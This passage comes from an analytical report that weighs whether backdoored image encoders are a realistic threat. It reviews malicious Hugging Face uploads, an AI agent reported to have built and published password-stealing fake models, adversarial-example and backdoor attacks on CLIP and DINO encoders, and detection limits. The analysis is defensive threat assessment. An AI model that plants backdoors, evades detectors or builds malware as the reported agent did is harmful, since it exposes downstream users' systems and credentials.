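In the same week, the security company JFrog caught an AI agent publishing fake language models that stole passwords and keys, as ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes. The agent's first upload ran on the agent's own machine fourteen seconds after publication and exposed the agent's API key and database password. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the agent's repositories that day. JFrog found no data stolen from anyone else, and nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

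Some repositories that claim to offer a model contain only malware. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the remote-control malware Ali and Case caught in spring 2026 came from a repository that offered a language model but held only a 10.2-kilobyte file.

The closest case in computer vision involves Ultralytics, whose YOLO models detect objects in pictures. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, describe how attackers exploited a flaw to publish tampered versions of the company's software package, which many vision systems run. The attackers used these versions to install hidden cryptocurrency miners.

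The rates of malicious uploads found by scans vary widely. Düzgün found one malicious repository in about 655,000, while Ali and Case found one in about 2,600 on the same hub. They also cite another team's earlier study, which found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700. The rates probably differ more because the teams looked for different things than because the hub changed.

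None of these cases involves an image encoder with a deliberate backdoor in its weights, so the record contains no confirmed use of the attack in *BadEncoder* outside research.

### Trust in the source

The best evidence that people use models from doubtful sources comes from Nguyen and colleagues. They searched code on GitHub for 16,977 models that a security database had flagged as unsafe, and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one project. In total, 5,040 projects used at least one flagged model. One flagged text classifier had about 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 projects. Some developers loaded a flagged model with the option that lets code supplied with the model run on their computer.

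However, a flag is a poor measure of whether a source deserves trust. The flagged model that appeared most often in the code was a tiny one that Hugging Face publishes for software tests, so the 350 projects that used it were at little risk. The database also covers all kinds of models, whereas most image encoder downloads are of models from a few large publishers. Most people who use CLIP or DINOv3 have some reason to trust the supplier, because OpenAI and Meta are well-known companies with reputations to protect.

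A defender of the premise can reply that a supplier's good reputation is not evidence about a particular set of weights. Users cannot check how Meta trained DINOv3, just as a hospital cannot check how a stranger trained a pathology encoder.

That reply changes the premise, which as worded is true of a minority of users, mainly those who need specialised encoders or get copies from unfamiliar accounts. The weaker claim that users cannot verify the supplier's honesty is true of nearly everyone. But the argument then depends more on motive, because someone making it has to explain why a supplier with good reasons to be honest would cheat.

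### Motives and deterrents

The known attackers wanted passwords, cryptocurrency and computing power. The Mir2k program could empty cryptocurrency wallets, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle. Such malware can make money the day it runs, whoever the victim is. Ordinary criminals have little reason to wait for a backdoored encoder, which earns nothing until somebody deploys a system built on it and that system receives an image with the trigger.

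More patient attackers might have a reason to supply a malicious encoder. An intelligence service might want its vehicles to pass another country's cameras unrecognised, a fraud ring might want forged documents to pass an identity check, and a seller of counterfeit goods might want to get past a marketplace's image filter. These motives are plausible but conjectural, and none of the hub attacks described above had such an aim.

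A supplier may also plant a trigger for a legitimate reason. *SSL-WM* proposes a watermark that makes an encoder map specially marked images to a distinctive part of the embedding space, so the owner can test whether a rival's product contains a stolen copy. But if an employee leaked the mark, outsiders could use it to disturb every system built on the encoder.

A large laboratory has strong reasons not to plant a harmful backdoor. It would risk its whole business for a benefit it could probably get more safely another way. Publishing the weights would also put the evidence on thousands of other people's computers, where the laboratory could not delete it, and a detector invented years later could still expose the backdoor. The laboratory would also have to trust every employee who knew about the backdoor to stay silent, including those who later left on bad terms.

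An API company faces the same damage to its reputation but leaves less evidence, because it can plant the backdoor for one customer and remove it afterwards.

An unknown uploader has little to lose. Unknown uploaders also have few users, but some have found ways to attract more. The fake OpenAI repository used a famous name. The account Mir2k created 14 repositories in one day, and 12 of them were empty and named after models that people expected companies to release soon. The account's two real uploads had 1,946 downloads within about five days. An attacker could also buy an established account or a small company that already has users.

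This kind of reach may not last, though. Malware needs only one careless user to open a file, but a malicious encoder supplier needs users to adopt the encoder and keep it in a working system for months, and in that time they may learn that the account is fake.

### Guessing the task

A supplier who publishes weights has to pick the class and the reference image in advance, though this takes less guesswork if the encoder is specialised. API companies and hosts have little need to guess because they see the customer's images.

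Some systems have no labels for an attacker to guess. An image search engine finds the stored pictures whose embeddings are closest to that of the query, so the attacker only needs to choose a picture for the query to resemble. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, tested this without a backdoor, by adding specially computed noise to images given to honest encoders. The average success rate, measured by how often a search returned pictures of the attacker's class, ranged from 79.64% to 99.93% across nine combinations of datasets. A backdoor that produces the same embeddings should mislead the search in the same way. Vision-language models also remove much of the guessing, since they can describe whatever picture the embedding suggests.

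Some attackers do not care which wrong answer the system gives. For example, a seller of banned goods needs the filter to miss them, but does not benefit further if it labels them as a specific harmless object, such as a teapot.

The objection is stronger when the attacker has a particular victim in mind. That victim may choose another encoder, or may fine-tune the attacker's encoder heavily or use it for something unexpected. A supplier who publishes weights to thousands of people can accept many failures, but must find a way to benefit from whichever users are vulnerable. An intelligence service interested in one border crossing knows how it would benefit, but it can't make the border police choose its encoder.

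### Presenting the trigger

Many vision systems accept pictures from strangers, including those used for image search, social networks, insurance and online identity checks. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) submitted 100 altered photographs by hand to the image search services of Google, Baidu and the Chinese shopping sites Taobao and JD. The alterations were meant to make the services identify each picture as a hen, and they worked up to 84% of the time. The attack used no backdoor, but someone who knew a backdoor's trigger could submit pictures just as easily.

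Other systems are much harder to reach. To trigger a backdoor in a factory's inspection camera or a hospital's slide scanner, an attacker would need access to the products or the slides. Someone with that access could often do the damage directly, for example by swapping two patients' samples.

The stop sign example that researchers often use has a similar weakness, because a vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign can steal it or cover it with a bag. The best reply is that a trigger, such as a small white sticker, can look harmless and work in many places. Human drivers would still see a stop sign, and the police would have little reason to remove the sticker. But the attacker would still need to know which cars use the encoder and have something to gain from a crash.

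A supplier of weights usually doesn't know which products contain its encoder, because companies rarely announce which one they use. This is a small obstacle on a site that accepts uploads, since the attacker can submit a few marked pictures and see whether any get through. Failed attempts have almost no downside for the attacker, although a site that stores uploads may have evidence of them.

An API company does not need a trigger. It receives every image before it answers, so it could return a false embedding whenever it recognises a particular car or face. Nobody would have to stick anything on the car or tell its owner. The same is true of a company that hosts somebody else's encoder.

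### Staying hidden

A backdoored encoder can be as accurate as a clean one on ordinary pictures, and some attacks evade the detectors made to find them. Defenders of the argument can therefore say that no cases are on record because hardly anybody would notice such a backdoor.

They have a point, because the scans of the hub checked for harmful code and instructions, not for backdoors in the weights. Düzgün offers a tool that rebuilds a clean file from a malicious one but leaves the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in them would remain. The searches found no backdoored encoders, but that is almost no evidence of how many there are.

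But this reply only removes a piece of evidence against the threat, without supplying any for it. The record would look the same whether nobody had ever planted a backdoor in a public encoder or a few capable attackers had. If someone finds the motives unconvincing, the difficulty of seeing the attack gives them no reason to change their mind.

The backdoor may also be harder to keep secret than it seems. Researchers examine public encoders, and they found what looks like an unintended trigger in an OpenCLIP model. The attacker also has to use the backdoor to gain anything, and each use puts a marked image into somebody else's system. An investigator who collected several unexplained errors might notice the same white square in all of them. Attackers make mistakes outside the model too, as the AI agent did when it published its own password.

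A direct search for simple backdoors would be feasible. At the speed DECREE reached on small encoders, one GPU could check 10,000 of them in about two days. Large encoders would take longer, false alarms would need further study, and the search would miss attacks designed to evade DECREE. It could still expose anyone who had used the published *BadEncoder* method, and a clean result would be stronger evidence against such backdoors than their absence from malware reports.

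API customers cannot run this search, so the premise is strongest for an API.

### Easier attacks

Apruzzese and colleagues argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that real attackers mostly defeat machine-learning systems by simple means, without the optimisation methods that researchers study. The cases on Hugging Face fit that description, since a malicious script is more useful for stealing passwords than a carefully trained encoder.

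Developers also mostly report ordinary problems. Nguyen, Le and Babar collected about 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and linked GitHub projects, used a trained classifier to pick out 312,868 that concerned security, and read a sample of 753. The most frequent problems included incompatible software packages and files that could run code when opened. Developers can only report what they notice, so the study cannot show that backdoors are rare, but it helps explain why developers spend their time on other problems.

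AI agents may make sophisticated attacks more common by reducing the skill an attacker needs. The agent that JFrog caught could write, publish and test malware, and a similar agent could probably run the published code for planting a backdoor. Using an agent would not make the backdoor more profitable, though, and this agent's operator was also trying to steal passwords.

#### Adversarial examples

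The closest rival to a backdoor is an adversarial example, an image that somebody has altered so that an honest model misreads it. Suppose an attacker wants an image x to get the same embedding as a reference image r. With an honest encoder f, the attacker looks for a small change δ to the image:

find δ such that f(x + δ) ≈ f(r), with |δ| ≤ ε

With a backdoor, the supplier chooses the trigger t first and changes the encoder:

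find f′ such that f′(x⊕t) ≈ f′(r) for every image x

The first attack doesn't require a dishonest supplier, because anyone can download CLIP, compute δ with exact gradients and use the result on systems that contain CLIP. The attacker doesn't need to know the downstream task, so researchers call the resulting images downstream-agnostic adversarial examples.

An early version, AdvEncoder, appeared in 2023 in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*. Zhou, Hu and colleagues made a single pattern that works on many images, either as faint noise over the whole picture or as a visible patch covering 3% of it. They prepared the patterns with CIFAR10 pictures and attacked encoders that had been trained on ImageNet by 14 different methods. In traffic-sign classifiers, the patch caused errors on 91.3% to 99.3% of images, depending on the encoder, and the noise on 64% to 82%. The patch still worked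 after users fine-tuned the whole encoder.

These attacks make the classifier give a wrong answer but do not let the attacker choose which one. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) describes another such attack on DINOv2 and similar encoders. The noise is computed separately for each picture in 50 steps, and the same altered picture can mislead both a classifier and a program that outlines objects.

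Lei and colleagues went further and made the system give the same answer as for a picture the attacker chose. They trained a small network to produce the noise for each new image. Against CLIP, the attack succeeded between 67.67% and 100% of the time across nine combinations of datasets. Fine-tuning offered little protection in their tests on smaller encoders, where the average success rate was at least 84%.

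Lei and colleagues counted a success whenever the altered image got the same label as the chosen picture, even if that label was wrong. So their attack, like the backdoor in *BadEncoder*, gives a useful label only if the classifier labels the chosen picture correctly. But their attacker can choose the picture after the system is running, test several and keep the best, which a publisher of backdoored weights cannot do.

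#### What a backdoor adds

A backdoor's main advantage is that one simple mark can produce a chosen answer on almost any image. When Lei and colleagues replaced their tailored noise with one fixed pattern for all images, the average success rate across seven encoders fell from above 99.9% to 34.94%, 76.08% and 9.13% on three datasets. BadEncoder's fixed white square usually succeeded more than 95% of the time when the reference image was suitable.

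Other researchers have reduced this advantage. Xu and colleagues used a public CLIP model to make one fixed pattern that pushes images towards a class the attacker names in words. They tested it on classifiers that other people had trained, and made it without access to those classifiers or their training data. The average success rate was 96.51% on CIFAR10, which has ten classes, and 67.14% on ImageNet, which has a thousand.

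The attacker in Xu and colleagues' tests has to know the classifier's list of labels, and the noise was strong enough for people to see. Even so, ten volunteers classed only 32.7% of the images with the strongest noise as abnormal. When Xu and colleagues halved the noise's strength, most people could no longer see it, and the attack's success rate on CIFAR10 fell to 71.1%.

An attacker may not even need to compute gradients, because Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) published a downloadable collection of ready-made patterns in *X-Transfer Attacks*. They optimised each pattern against a large pool of CLIP encoders so that it would also work on encoders and vision-language models outside the pool.

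A backdoor still has an advantage in the physical world. Faint noise that is easy to add to an image file is very hard to add to a road sign, but a supplier can train an encoder to respond to a plain sticker. AdvEncoder's patch could perhaps be printed as a sticker too, but Zhou and colleagues tested it only in digital images, and it does not let the attacker choose the label.

A supplier that wants secrecy has a reason to choose either attack. A trigger works only for people who know it or find it, so the supplier can keep it for itself or sell it. Anyone can make adversarial examples for a public encoder, but the examples leave nothing in the weights for an investigator to find, which may matter more to a supplier with a reputation to protect.

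An API company can have both advantages. It can compute adversarial examples for its own encoder with exact gradients, while outsiders have to estimate gradients or hope that patterns made for another encoder will work. An attack that Lei and colleagues prepared on an encoder trained with SimCLR had success rates ranging from 19.59% to 99.87% on eight others. The company could therefore mislead its customers' systems with altered images without tampering with its service.

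| | Adversarial example | Backdoor in the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a dishonest supplier or re-publisher | No | Yes |
| Who can use it | Anyone with the encoder or a similar one | Anyone who knows the trigger |
| Change to the image | Usually faint noise, often different for each image | One mark, as simple as a white square |
| When the attacker chooses the target | At the time of the attack | Before releasing the encoder |
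| Evidence in the weights | None | The backdoor |

Defences might eventually make adversarial examples less useful to attackers. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* proposes one that users apply while fine-tuning. If such defences worked well against adversarial examples but not against backdoors, attackers would have more reason to tamper with encoders.

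For now, an attacker who can upload digital images to a system built on a public encoder seldom needs a backdoor. A backdoor is worth the effort mainly for an attacker who needs a physical mark to produce a chosen output, or who wants to give an untrained accomplice a trigger that works on any image.

### Ratings for four parties

In the table, "strong" means the evidence and reasoning support the premise for that party, and "weak" means they mostly count against it. The hosting company runs an encoder that someone else published. The last row compares a backdoor trained into the encoder with other attacks. For an API company or a host, the easiest alternative is to swap embeddings in its own code, so a weak rating in that row does not make the company less dangerous.

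| Premise | Large laboratory publishing weights | Unknown uploader | API company | Hosting company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users have no reason to trust the source | Weak: it has a reputation to protect, though users cannot check its training | Strong: some users adopt models from accounts they know nothing about | Weak: most sellers are established companies, though customers cannot inspect the encoder | Moderate: customers may reach the host through a reseller and never choose it |
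| It has reach and would want a backdoor | Weak: it has the most reach but also the most to lose, and cannot recall the evidence | Moderate: it has little to lose but must borrow, buy or build its reach | Weak to moderate: exposure would be ruinous, but it can target one customer and clean up | Weak to moderate: it has the same incentives, usually with fewer customers |
| It can guess the task | Moderate: common tasks are predictable, but users may fine-tune | Moderate: strong if it offers a specialised encoder | Strong: it sees the customer's images | Strong: it sees the customer's images |
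| Somebody can present the trigger and gain | Weak: it seldom knows where its encoder runs and has little to gain | Moderate: it can try marked pictures on sites that accept uploads | Moderate: it can act on any image without a trigger, but the gain is unclear | Moderate: it can also act on any image, with the same doubt about the gain |
| The tampering stays hidden | Moderate: detectors miss some backdoors, but anyone can examine the file for years | Moderate: few people examine an obscure file, but a copy of a known encoder can be compared with the original | Strong: customers see only embeddings, and the company can remove the evidence | Moderate: customers can compare suspicious answers with the published encoder's |
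| No easier attack would serve as well | Weak: adversarial examples already work on its honest encoder | Weak: malware pays sooner, except for an attacker who needs a physical trigger | Weak: it can swap embeddings in code or compute adversarial examples privately | Weak: it can swap embeddings in code and leave the published weights alone |
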